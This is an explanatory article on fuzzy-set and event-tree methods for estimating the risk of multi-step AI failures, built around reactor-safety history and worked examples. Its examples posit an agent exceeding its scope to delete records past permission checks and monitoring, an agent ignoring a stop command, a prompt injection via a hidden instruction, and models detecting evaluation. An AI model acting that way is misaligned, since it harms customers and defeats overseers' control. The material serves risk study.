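# Fuzzy and linguistic methods for estimating the risk of multi-step AI failures

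## Failure chains, event trees and the shortage of data

Analysts use fuzzy and linguistic methods to estimate risk when experts have opinions about how likely a failure is but there are few records to count. The experts answer in ordinary words, such as "low" or "medium". Analysts turn each word into a fuzzy number, which is a range of values, each graded by how well it fits the word. They then calculate with these ranges instead of exact probabilities.

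The methods are of interest for failure chains, which are sequences of events that end in harm and in which each event makes the next one possible. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI example. A developer releases an insufficiently safeguarded model that can devise highly convincing phishing schemes (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or access). Criminals adapt it for attacks, and existing defences do not detect the new method. The attack then either causes only minor disruption or compromises critical national infrastructure and brings down much of the power grid. There is no record of how often that whole sequence occurs, but an analyst can break it into steps and assess them one at a time. The event tree is a long-established tool for doing this.

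### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree is a diagram that starts from one initiating event and splits at each later step into success or failure. The analyst writes the steps across the top in roughly chronological order. A path follows one branch at each step, and its final outcome is called its end state. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale application of event trees to catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system was the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of accidents at American nuclear power plants.

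The study's appendix on the method, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), takes a broken pipe in a reactor's cooling system as its initiating event. Five safety functions should respond: shutting down the reactor, cooling the core, removing radioactivity from the air inside the containment building, removing heat from that building, and keeping the building intact. Each can succeed or fail, so the full tree has 2⁵, or 32, paths, but many of them make no physical sense. If the first injection of cooling water fails, the core melts and the containment will surely fail too, so analysts can drop any branch on which the building stays intact. For a large pipe break in a pressurised-water reactor, the more detailed trees allowed roughly 4,000 combinations, and the analysts kept about 150.

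A fault tree instead starts with one undesired event, such as the failure of a main engine in NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), and works backward to its causes. AND gates join causes that must all occur together, and OR gates join causes when any one is enough. Engineers often use both diagrams in the same assessment. The event tree shows what may follow a pipe break, and a fault tree for each safety system gives the probability that the system fails when the plant needs it. The 1975 team obtained most of its safety system failure probabilities this way.

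The number on a failure branch, called the branch probability, is the probability that the step fails given everything that has already happened on that path. The condition matters in the reactor study because a single control system started both the removal of radioactivity and the removal of heat. If radioactivity removal has worked, the start signal must have arrived, so the analyst leaves signal faults out of the probability that heat removal fails. Heat removal is more likely to fail on a path where radioactivity removal has failed, because a missing signal may be the reason. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that the form of the tree does not imply that failures are independent.

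The probability of a whole path follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability that A and B both happen equals the probability of A times the probability of B among the cases where A has happened, written P(B | A). Applying the rule again for each further step gives, for four events:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

The equation holds whether or not the steps influence one another, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps in the path. Errors arise when analysts use a safeguard's general failure rate instead of its failure rate on that particular path.

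### An agent outside its scope

Suppose a company deploys an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using the company's software tools. The agent acts outside its authorised scope (A), for instance by trying to delete customer records when its task was only to read them. The permission check fails to stop it (B), monitoring misses the action (C), and nobody reverses the damage in time (D). Let the four branch probabilities be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

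A is the initiating event, and three safeguards follow it. A full tree would have eight paths, but this one has four because once one safeguard works, the later ones are not needed.

| What happens | Calculation | Probability per deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays within its scope, so the tree never starts | 1 − 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The permission check stops the action | 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.08 |
| The check fails, monitoring catches the action | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.014 |
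| Check and monitoring fail, the company reverses the damage in time | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.003 |
| All three safeguards fail and harm follows | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.003 |

The chain from A to D therefore has a probability of 0.003 per deployment. Out of 1,000 deployments, the agent would on average exceed its scope in 100. The check would stop 80 of those, monitoring would catch 14 of the remaining 20, and the company would repair the damage in 3 of the last 6, leaving 3 that end in harm.

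The 0.3 for monitoring applies only to the 20 cases that got past the check. The share of all out-of-scope actions that monitoring would miss may be quite different, and is probably lower, because an action that gets past a permission check may also look ordinary in a log.

Each branch also needs a definition of failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required both a criterion (what counts as failing) and a context (the conditions under which the system has to work). One of the reactors had a spray system with four independent sets of equipment, and the regulator's rules called for two. The analysts counted fewer than two working sets as a failure, although a single set would still have removed a significant amount of heat. "Monitoring misses it" requires a similar decision. If one expert counts an alert that reaches an engineer after six hours as a catch and another counts it as a miss,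 their probabilities for C are not comparable.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Two kinds of uncertainty can lie behind a figure such as 0.2. The first is chance variation. Even if the company knew that its permission check fails for one out-of-scope action in five, it could not tell whether the check would fail the next time, and further study of the same system would not change that. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The company may not know whether the rate is one in five, one in fifty or one in two, and more evidence would reduce this uncertainty.

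A single number does not show which kind it reflects. A company that had logged 5,000 out-of-scope actions and found that the check failed on 1,000 of them would write down 0.2, but a consultant who has never seen the software might guess the same number. Multiplying guesses compounds their errors. If the true value at every step of the example were twice the stated one, the chain's probability would be 0.048, sixteen times the estimate. If every true value were half the stated one, the probability would be below 0.0002.

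The Reactor Safety Study ran into this difficulty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged that there was too little operating experience with reactors to estimate the risk purely by counting past accidents. For pipe breaks, the analysts could assign only one probability with a wide error band. The agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, recounts what followed in the Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*. The executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with a confidence that hid how uncertain they were. A review committee that the Commission created in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the Commission disavowed the summary. Two months later, in 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had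 identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The accident suggested that the analysts had found important paths to an accident even where their figures were unreliable, though one accident cannot confirm a probability.

### Why AI steps have few usable failure rates

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Norman Rasmussen, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology nuclear engineer who directed the study, proposed in 1972 to combine the probabilities of innumerable failure chains of reactor components, and he counted on an expanding body of operational data. An advanced AI model, as Touzet and colleagues explain, has no comparable set of components that people designed and can interpret one by one. An optimisation procedure fits its internal structure to data, and its developers have no complete blueprint of the result.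 The permission check in the example may be ordinary software with an ordinary failure record, but how often the agent tries to exceed its scope, and how good it is at finding a way round the check, depend largely on the model.

The alternative would be to measure each step as a whole, either in tests close to real conditions or from past incidents. Touzet and colleagues regard this as the ideal but find neither source adequate. One reason is that continuous improvement in AI can suddenly shift the probabilities of the associated risks, as Jackson and colleagues note. A rate measured for one model may therefore not carry over to its successor. Attackers also adapt. Someone phishing can use what they learned from 100 failures to design attempt 101, so an analyst who treats all the attempts as alike will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

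Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, measure capability. A benchmark may show that an agent can find a stray password and use it, but not how often the agent would do so at work or what damage would follow. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as its output. The tests also have weaknesses, several of which came up at the workshop of 22 experts that Jackson and colleagues drew on. One is saturation, where scores bunch near the maximum and no longer distinguish systems. Another is evaluation awareness, where a model can detect that it is being tested and may behave differently.

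Incident reports come closest to what an analyst wants, but they are selective. Participants at the same workshop worried about selection effects and about developers who highlight good examples and leave out failures. Many reports don't describe the tools or capabilities involved, and it can be hard to establish how far the AI system, rather than a person, was responsible.

The agent example also lacks a denominator. The press may well report a case in which all four steps went wrong, but probably not the 80 cases in which the permission check worked. Without those cases, nobody outside the company can calculate how often the check fails, though the company may have the logs. Touzet and colleagues list this kind of unequal access to information as one cause of epistemic uncertainty about AI.

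### When an expert can say "low" but not 0.2

With so few records, analysts turn to expert judgement, which has long been used in fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies. It is slow and costly to collect and prone to mental biases. Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give informed judgements at all without earlier data to calibrate against, a difficulty that applies directly to AI.

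A security engineer may have good reasons to call the failure of a permission check unlikely. She has read the code, she knows similar checks in other products, and she trusts this one more than she trusts the monitoring. But she can't tell from this whether the probability is 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. If the analyst insists on a number, she will supply one, and it will be multiplied with the others as if it were a measured rate. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people tend to give numerical indicators too much weight, especially when they seem precise.

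Leaving the answers in words avoids that false precision but prevents calculation, since nobody can multiply "low" by "medium". A common compromise is a semi-quantitative scale, which assigns a number to each verbal category. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, uses standard scores to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks. But if each word becomes a single number, the calculation no longer reflects the vagueness of the expert's answer.

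Fuzzy methods are meant to carry that vagueness through the calculation in four stages. First, each expert picks a linguistic term, a word from a fixed list, for every step in the chain. The analyst then replaces each term with a fuzzy number, which spreads the word over a band of probabilities around a most typical value. Next, the analyst aggregates the experts' answers, merging them into a single answer for each step. Finally, the analyst multiplies the fuzzy numbers along the path from A to D. This gives a graded range of probabilities for the chain, instead of the ordinary event tree's 0.003.

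## What a membership grade says and what a probability says

A fuzzy estimate of a failure chain contains both probabilities, such as the 0.003 in the agent example, and membership grades, which measure how well each probability fits the experts' words. People often confuse the two because both range from 0 to 1, and the mistake can make an estimate several times too high.

### Fuzzy sets and membership functions

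Lotfi Zadeh introduced membership grades in *Fuzzy Sets* (1965) to describe classes that have no exact boundary, such as tall men or numbers much greater than 1. A fuzzy set allows partial membership. Its membership function gives each object x a number f(x) from 0 to 1, called the grade of x in the set, where 1 means full membership and 0 means none. If the function takes only the values 0 and 1, the fuzzy set is an ordinary set.

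For "numbers much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested these grades, among others:

| Number | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 0 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1 |

He described such a list as precise but subjective. Someone else could give 10 a grade of 0.4, and no experiment would show which grade was right. The example also involves no randomness, since the number 10 is known exactly and the 0.2 concerns only how well it fits the phrase. Zadeh attributed this kind of imprecision to the lack of sharp criteria for membership and called the fuzzy set "completely nonstatistical in nature".

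Descriptions of AI incidents often have the same problem. Suppose an agent ignores a stop command for twenty minutes and then obeys. The company has a complete log, and nobody disputes what happened. Its staff may still disagree about whether this was a loss of control, because the phrase has no agreed boundary. A reviewer could give the incident a grade of 0.7 in the fuzzy set "loss of control", and rereading the log would not move the grade towards 0 or 1.

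### The two bottles

The computer scientist James Bezdek used an example to illustrate the difference between membership grades and probabilities. In the version in *Relationship of fuzzy classifiers to statistical classifiers and neural classifiers*, a person dying of thirst in the desert receives two bottles. One label gives the liquid a membership grade of 0.9 in the class of non-poisonous drinking water. The other gives a 90% probability of pure drinking water and a 10% probability of poison.

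The bottle labelled with the membership grade turns out to hold swamp water, which is unpleasant but close enough to drinking water for a grade of 0.9. The bottle labelled with the probability turns out to hold poison, but its label was still correct because one such bottle in ten would be poisonous.

Suppose the traveller can test both liquids before drinking. On the bottle labelled with a probability, the 0.9 changes to 0 if the test finds poison and to 1 if it finds pure water. In the other bottle, the test finds swamp water, and the grade stays at 0.9 because whoever wrote the label already knew what the liquid was and was grading it. The grade would change only if the label had described the wrong liquid, or if people changed their minds about what counts as drinking water.

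The high grade in the example makes the bottle a safe choice only if whoever defined the membership function reserved high grades for harmless liquids. If the class were "clear, fresh-tasting liquids", a deadly solution could have a grade of 0.9.

W. H. Woodall and R. E. Davis published comments on Bezdek's editorial. Bezdek (1994) replied in *The thirsty traveler visits Gamont* with two more illustrations. He denied having a poor opinion of probability and claimed only that membership is more useful in some cases. For example, a membership grade suits the question of whether someone is "old", while a probability suits the result of a coin toss.

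### How the two kinds of number combine

Grades and probabilities also follow different rules. In the table, A and B stand for two descriptions of the same thing when the rule is about grades, and for two events when it is about probabilities.

| | Grades, under Zadeh's 1965 rules | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Not A | 1 − grade of A | 1 − P(A) |
| A or B | The larger of the two grades | P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) |
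| A and B | The smaller of the two grades | P(A) × P(B \| A) |
| A and not A | Anything from 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| Total over a complete list of categories | No fixed total | 1, if the categories do not overlap |

Suppose the reviewer grades the twenty-minute incident as "minor" to degree 0.4, "serious" to degree 0.7 and "catastrophic" to degree 0.1. These grades add up to 1.2, which is allowed because the categories overlap. *A note on the potentials of probabilistic and fuzzy logic* (2022) states more generally that an object's grades in a family of fuzzy sets may add up to less than 1, exactly 1 or more than 1. If an insurer instead divides all possible losses into three non-overlapping bands, their probabilities must add up to 1, because exactly one band will apply.

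In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2026) use grades to express how far a possible state of the world belongs on the list of states that a decision maker should consider. They point out that one can ask how a decision would change if one state's grade rose and all the others stayed the same. One can't ask this about probabilities, because when one rises, at least one other must fall. An expert can therefore raise the grade for "catastrophic" from 0.1 to 0.3 without changing her other answers, whereas with probabilities she would have to decide which others to lower by a total of 0.2.

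The entry for "A and not A" is the smaller of the grades for "A" and "not A". If the incident was a loss of control to degree 0.7, it was "not a loss of control" to degree 0.3, so the entry is 0.3. The result is at most 0.5, which it reaches when both grades are 0.5. This is a reasonable description of a borderline case, as when people answer "it was and it wasn't". It would be absurd as a probability, since no event both happens and fails to happen. *Introduction to Fuzzy Set Theory*, a text in NASA's archive, applies the same arithmetic to paradoxes such as a card with "The sentence on the other side is true" on one face and "The sentence on the other side is false" on the other. It gives such a statement and its negation the same truth value t, so t = 1 − t, which holds for 0.5 but not for 0 or 1.

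The ceiling of 0.5 depends on the minimum rule. Zadeh also defined a product of fuzzy sets, which multiplies their grades, and under that rule "A and not A" can reach only 0.25. Analysts have to choose a rule for combining grades, whereas the rule for combining probabilities follows from the definition of conditional probability.

For failure chains, the important row is "A and B". The minimum rule gives the grade of the combination from the two separate grades alone, but the probability of the combination also depends on how often A and B occur together. Suppose that over 100 out-of-scope actions, the permission check fails on 20 and monitoring would miss 20. If they are the same 20 actions, both safeguards fail with probability 0.2. If the failures are independent, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, and if the two safeguards never fail on the same action, it is 0. The minimum rule gives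 0.2 in all three cases, which is the highest joint probability possible with these failure rates.

Applying the minimum rule to the four branch probabilities in the agent example (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5) would give 0.1 for the whole chain, about 33 times the correct value of 0.003. A fuzzy event tree for probabilities therefore still multiplies along the path.

### The probability of a vague event

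Terms like "fuzzy risk" refer to three ideas that differ in what is vague. In one, the event is vague. For example, a company may want to know the probability that its agent causes serious harm, although "serious harm" has no sharp boundary.

Zadeh (1968), in *Probability measures of Fuzzy events*, defined the probability of such an event as an average grade. The analyst multiplies the probability of each outcome by that outcome's grade in the fuzzy set and adds up the results:

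P(A) = f(x₁) × P(x₁) + f(x₂) × P(x₂) + …

Suppose all three safeguards have failed and the agent has destroyed some customer records for good. The figures are again invented.

| Records lost | Probability, once harm has occurred | Grade in "serious harm" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.43. Since harm occurs in 0.003 of deployments, the probability of serious harm per deployment is 0.43 × 0.003, or about 0.0013.

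*The P-T Probability Framework for Semantic Communication, Falsification, Confirmation, and Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) distinguishes the two numbers in the calculation. A membership grade is the truth value of a statement about one case, such as "losing 1,000 records is serious harm". Zadeh's probability applies to the general description "serious harm" before anyone knows which case will occur.

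The 0.43 is hard to check against past incidents because it is not the frequency of any event the company could count. If the company counted every loss of at least 1,000 records as serious, the probability of a serious loss would be 0.5. With a threshold of 10,000, it would be 0.2. A system that always lost the same number of records would also score 0.43 if that loss had a grade of 0.43, even though its outcome involves no chance. Anyone who publishes such a figure should publish the grades with it.

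*A Fundamental Probabilistic Fuzzy Logic Framework Suitable for Causal Reasoning* (2022) raises a related objection. If a whole number from 1 to 10 is picked at random, what is the probability that it is 3 and that 3 is low? According to the paper, Zadeh's theory cannot answer the part about the number being 3. His formula seems to give a figure for the combination, one tenth of 3's membership grade in "low". But that figure again mixes the chance of drawing a 3 with the vagueness of "low", which the person asking may have wanted to keep separate.

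### A vague probability for a definite event

A fuzzy probability is the reverse case, in which the event is precisely defined but its probability is vague. An engineer might say it is "likely" that monitoring will fail to raise an alert within an hour of an out-of-scope deletion. Anyone can check afterwards whether an alert came within the hour, but "likely" covers a range of probabilities.

*Selecting Uncertainty Calculi and Granularity* (2013) lists such words and defines each by a fuzzy number on the scale from 0 to 1. If "likely" is the triangular fuzzy number (0.5, 0.7, 0.9), for instance, then the value 0.7 has grade 1. The grades fall linearly on either side and reach 0 at 0.5 and 0.9, so 0.6 and 0.8 each have grade 0.5.

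Here a grade measures how well a candidate value of p, the probability that monitoring fails, fits the word "likely". A grade of 0.5 for p = 0.6 means that 0.6 is a half-acceptable reading of "likely", not that p has a 50% chance of being 0.6. The grades for p = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 add up to 2, so they cannot be the probabilities of three competing hypotheses.

The fuzzy number can also come from statistical data instead of a word. *A Fundamental Probabilistic Fuzzy Logic Framework Suitable for Causal Reasoning* also reviews the work of the mathematician James Buckley, who built fuzzy probabilities from statistical confidence intervals. A sentence can combine a vague event with a vague probability, as in "Serious harm is unlikely", and an analyst who wants to test it later has to define both terms.

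### Possibility and necessity

Once an expert has said that p is "likely", the membership grade of each value also measures how possible it is that p has that value. There is only one true value of p, and the word limits what it could be. Zadeh (1978), in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*, illustrated this with the sentence "John is young". His membership function for "young" gives ages up to 20 a grade of 1, age 30 a grade of 0.5 and ages from 40 up a grade of 0. Age 28 has a grade of about 0.7, which measures how compatible 28 is with the word "young". If all you know is that John is young, 0.7 is also the possibility that he is 28.

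Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, distinguish a fuzzy set from a possibility distribution. The fuzzy set "young" contains many ages at once, each to some degree, whereas a possibility distribution for John's age ranks alternatives of which only one can be true. Similarly, when an expert describes a particular step as "likely", the fuzzy number for that word becomes a possibility distribution over p.

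Possibility is weaker than probability. In Zadeh's best-known illustration, a man called Hans eats some number of eggs for breakfast, and the possibility of each number is how easily he could eat that many.

| Eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hans could easily eat three eggs but seldom does, and he could manage five but never does. High possibility therefore does not imply high probability, although an impossible event must be improbable. Zadeh measured how well the two rows agree by multiplying each possibility by the probability below it and adding the results, which gives 1 for Hans. If Hans were certain to eat eight eggs, the sum would be 0.2. Zadeh called this an approximate formalisation of a rule of thumb, not a precise law.

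The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of their two possibilities, whereas the probabilities of exclusive events add up. For example, the possibility that Hans eats five or six eggs is 0.8. The possibility of "A and B" is at most the smaller of the two, and equals it only under a condition Zadeh called noninteraction. So the minimum rule for grades does not always hold for the possibilities of events.

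Each possibility has a counterpart called necessity. Dubois and Prade define it as

necessity of A = 1 − possibility of not-A

An event is necessary to the extent that its opposite is impossible. Suppose customer records have vanished and investigators are considering three causes, of which exactly one is right. They give possibility 1 to a hidden instruction in a document that misled the agent, 0.6 to an ambiguous request from an employee, and 0.2 to a fault in the database software. The possibility that the cause was not a hidden instruction is the larger of the other two values, 0.6, so the necessity of a hidden instruction is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. Its possibility of 1 means only that the investigators have no evidence against it.

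Under one interpretation, necessity is a lower bound on probability and possibility is an upper bound. The probability of a hidden instruction would then lie between 0.4 and 1, and that of a database fault between 0 and 0.2. Dubois and Prade link this interpretation to numerical possibilities that serve as upper bounds on probability. The interpretation does not suit every possibility distribution. If the investigators meant only to rank the three causes, they could replace 0.6 with 0.9 without changing the ranking, but the lower bound for a hidden instruction would fall from 0.4 to 0.1.

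Possibility theory can also represent complete ignorance. The investigators would give every cause possibility 1, which gives each one necessity 0. A single probability distribution must divide a total of 1 among the causes, and even an equal split commits the investigators to odds of two to one against each cause. Critics reply that probability can handle such cases without a second theory, and Singpurwalla and Booker (2004), in *Membership functions and probability measures of fuzzy sets*, examine the dispute from a statistician's perspective. Possibility measures are also a special case of the plausibility functions used in evidence theory.

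### Three sentences about loss of control

Each of the following sentences contains 0.7, but the number has a different meaning in each.

"This incident was a loss of control to degree 0.7" means that a known incident, such as the one in which the agent ignored a stop command for twenty minutes, fits the definition of loss of control to that degree. Changing the definition could change the grade, but further investigation would change it only if it revised what is known about the incident.

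"Loss of control has probability 0.7" is a statement about an unsettled question, and it needs a definition of loss of control and a time period. In the mailing-list thread *Possibility and probability/ Wenmackers*, Zadeh argued that nobody can separate "it is possible that p" from "it is probable that p" until p has a mathematically definite meaning. The company could define loss of control as a failure to stop the agent within an hour of the first attempt, and ask whether this will happen during the next year. At the end of the year, the answer will be yes or no. If a forecaster gives many events of this kind a probability of 0.7, about seven in ten of them should occur.

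The statement "0.7 is a fully acceptable reading of 'likely'" is about the meaning of a word. It gives the probability 0.7 a membership grade of 1, because the reading is fully acceptable. The statement gives no information about whether an agent will get out of control.

Using a membership grade as a probability leads to mistakes. Suppose a company has records of ten incidents, in each of which the agent ignored a stop command for twenty minutes and then obeyed. The reviewer has entered 0.7 under "loss of control" for all ten. An analyst who needs the probability that an incident turns into a loss of control copies 0.7 into the event tree, which then predicts about seven losses of control in the next ten incidents. But none of the recorded incidents was a loss of control under the one-hour definition, and all ten were if any ignored stop command counts. Because the incidents were alike,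 any sharp definition would classify all ten the same way.

Zadeh's 1968 formula would also give 0.7 here, because that is the average grade. The average is correct, but it isn't what the later steps require. For example, the next branch probability might be the chance that customers are harmed given that the company has lost control. It is unclear what that condition means for an incident that was a loss of control to degree 0.7.

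The same confusion can cause an error in the first step of the agent example. Suppose the agent read one customer table that it did not need, and a reviewer judged this outside its scope to degree 0.7. If an analyst enters 0.7 for A instead of 0.1, the chain's probability becomes 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.021, seven times the original estimate. The reviewer judged how far one action went beyond the agent's scope and had no information on how often the agent takes such actions.

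Misreading a probability as a grade is also dangerous. A manager who hears that loss of control has probability 0.7 may picture a partial loss, such as a slow response to commands, and prepare for that. But the forecast gives a 70% chance of a complete loss, which either happens or does not.

Some researchers interpret grades as probabilities. Zadeh, in *Fuzzy Set Theory and Probability Theory* (2011), traces the idea to a 1966 paper by V. J. Loginov, who suggested that a membership function could be a conditional probability. On one version of this view, the incident's 0.7 would mean that a randomly chosen reviewer, shown the log, has a 70% chance of calling the incident a loss of control. This probability describes how reviewers vary in judging a single incident, so it doesn't measure how often agents escape control.

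Analysts can get a branch probability from grades if they first turn the vague event into a sharp one. Zadeh described a way to do this with two thresholds in his 1965 paper. The company might count an incident as a loss of control if its grade is at least 0.8, as no loss of control if its grade is 0.3 or less, and as undecided in between. The twenty-minute incidents, at 0.7, would be undecided. Suppose 200 incidents include 12 in the top group and 30 undecided ones. The observed rate is 12 in 200, or 0.06, if none of the undecided incidents count, and 42 in 200, or 0.21, if all of them do.

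## Turning words such as "low" into fuzzy numbers

A company with 200 graded incidents can calculate a failure rate from them, but a company with none has to start from experts' words. The analyst must then decide which words the experts may use and which probabilities each word covers. These decisions can noticeably change the estimate, even when the experts' answers stay the same.

### Linguistic variables

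In *The Concept of a Linguistic Variable and Its Application to Approximate Reasoning* (1975), Zadeh defined a linguistic variable as one whose values are words or phrases instead of numbers. It has five parts: a name, a set of terms, the numerical range the terms describe, a rule for forming terms, and a rule that gives each term its meaning as a fuzzy set on that range. One of his examples was "age", with terms such as "young" and "very young" over a range of years.

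The rule for forming terms builds many terms from a few basic words. Zadeh usually modeled "very" by squaring the grades of the word that follows it, so an age with grade 0.5 in "young" has grade 0.25 in "very young". This works badly for risk scales because squaring leaves grades of 0 and 1 unchanged, so "very low" would have the same most typical probability as "low". A risk analyst can instead give the experts a short fixed list of terms and define each one separately.

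In the agent example, the variable is "probability that this step fails", its range is 0 to 1, and it has five terms.

| Term | Fuzzy number (lowest, most typical, highest) | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | (0.05, 0.1, 0.2) | A, the agent acts outside its scope |
| Low | (0.1, 0.2, 0.4) | B, the permission check fails to stop it |
| Fairly low | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | C, monitoring misses the action |
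| Medium | (0.3, 0.5, 0.7) | |
| High | (0.5, 0.8, 1.0) | |

An expert has rated the probability of A "very low", B "low" and C "fairly low". These are branch probabilities, so the rating for C applies to monitoring once the permission check has failed.

### Triangles and trapezoids

Two formulas give the grade of a probability x in a triangular fuzzy number (a, b, c):

grade of x = (x − a) / (b − a) between a and b

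grade of x = (c − x) / (c − b) between b and c

The grade is 0 outside the triangle. In "low", for example, 0.15 has grade (0.15 − 0.1) / (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.5, and 0.3 has grade (0.4 − 0.3) / (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.5. The triangle extends further to the right of its peak than to the left, which suits an expert who thinks the check could turn out much worse than expected but not much better.

Neighbouring terms overlap. The value 0.15 has grade 0.5 in both "very low" and "low", so an expert with that value in mind could reasonably choose either. Probabilities of 0.05 or less, and a probability of exactly 1, have grade 0 in every term, so no term describes a safeguard that almost never fails or one that always fails.

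A trapezoidal fuzzy number has four values because it has a flat top. In (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5), every probability from 0.3 to 0.4 has grade 1. This shape suits experts who consider a whole range typical rather than a single value. Kabir and Papadopoulos write in *A review of applications of fuzzy sets to safety and reliability engineering* that reliability engineers widely use triangles and trapezoids, although any shape is possible.

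### Who draws the shapes

The analyst often chooses which fuzzy number each word stands for. Kabir and Papadopoulos point out that this is subjective and that results may differ between users. The following table compares the agent example's scale with three others that use the same words. The first of these three comes from their review. The other two, a scale by Dokas and colleagues and an alternative to it, appear in *An interactive method of fuzzy probability elicitation in risk analysis* by Vicente, Jiménez and Mateos.

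| Scale | Very low | Low | Fairly low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent example | (0.05, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) |
| Review | (0, 0, 0.05, 0.2) | (0.05, 0.2, 0.35) | (0.2, 0.35, 0.5) |
| Dokas and colleagues | (0, 0, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5) |
| Alternative | (0, 0, 0, 0.25) | (0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25) | (0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45) |

Vicente and colleagues show how the choice of scale affects the result for a small fault tree. The undesired event occurs if two causes, rated "high" and "medium", occur together, or if a third cause, rated "low", occurs. For the same three ratings, Dokas's scale gives the undesired event the fuzzy number (0.35, 0.52, 0.52, 0.68), and the alternative scale gives (0.26, 0.41, 0.59, 0.73). The first has a single most typical value, 0.52, while the second has a range of most typical values from 0.41 to 0.59.

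The alternative scale would have a worse effect on a failure chain because 0 is the only value with grade 1 in its "very low". If an expert used that term for one step, the most typical value for the whole chain would be 0, however likely the other steps were.

Analysts who have some data can build a triangle from it. According to Kabir and Papadopoulos, one method uses the median failure probability of similar components and an error factor that the analyst chooses. Dividing the median by the factor gives the lowest value, and multiplying gives the highest. Suppose five comparable permission checks had failure probabilities of 0.08, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.6. The median is 0.2, and an error factor of 2 gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.4), the example's "low". Some researchers instead define the error factor as a percentage of the median to add and subtract. An error factor of 50% would then give (0.1, 0.2,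 0.3), so anyone who reports an error factor should also state which definition they used.

### Drawing a shape from bets and lotteries

On a fixed scale, the expert chooses the word but not the shape of its fuzzy number. Vicente and colleagues propose an interview that obtains a separate fuzzy number for each event. The interview relies on gambles, which statisticians have long used to find out people's subjective probabilities.

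Suppose the analyst wants the security engineer's view of step B. He offers her two gambles with the same prizes. In one, she wins €80 if the permission check fails on the next out-of-scope action and loses €20 if it works. In the other, a random draw gives her a probability p of winning, which he states. If she prefers the draw, she thinks the check's probability of failure is below p, so he lowers p and asks again. If she prefers to bet on the check, he raises p. Someone with an exact probability in mind would be indifferent at only one value of p, but the engineer has only a vague idea and is indifferent for every p from 0.1 to 0.3.

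The analyst then repeats the question in another form. He offers two opposite bets on the check itself. In one, she wins x euros if it fails and loses y if it works. In the other, she wins y if it works and loses x if it fails. If q is her probability of failure, the two bets are equally attractive when

q × x = (1 − q) × y, which gives q = y / (x + y)

For example, if x = 80 and y = 20, indifference means q = 0.2. (The published formula has x in the numerator, which is correct only if the stakes are swapped.) By varying the stakes, the analyst finds a second range of indifference, say from 0.15 to 0.4.

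The two ranges together span 0.1 to 0.4, which becomes the base of a trapezoid. They overlap from 0.15 to 0.3, which becomes its flat top. The engineer's fuzzy probability for B is therefore (0.1, 0.15, 0.3, 0.4). If the ranges had not overlapped, her answers would have been inconsistent.

Vicente and colleagues also measure consistency by dividing the width of the top by the width of the base. Here the score is 0.15 / 0.3, or 0.5. Two identical ranges would score 1, and ranges that touch at a single point would produce a triangle, which scores 0. When the shape comes from two rounds of gambles, a triangle is therefore a sign of barely consistent answers. This doesn't apply to the widely used triangles on a fixed scale, because they aren't produced that way.

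The method assumes that the expert's choices reflect only her probabilities, but someone who dislikes losing money may turn down a bet for that reason. The analyst also needs events that will settle the bets. An engineer can bet on next month's permission failures, but a bet on a global catastrophe would be pointless because nobody could collect the winnings. The paper demonstrates the procedure only with hypothetical answers, so it is not yet known how much bias the interview would remove with real experts.

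### How people read probability words

Psychologists have measured membership functions directly. In *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) showed participants pairs of spinners whose coloured areas represented probabilities. Participants judged which spinner a term such as "doubtful" or "likely" described better, and by how much. The researchers used many such comparisons to calculate a membership function for each person and each term. In a separate task, each person's functions also predicted which of two terms they would choose to describe a spinner.

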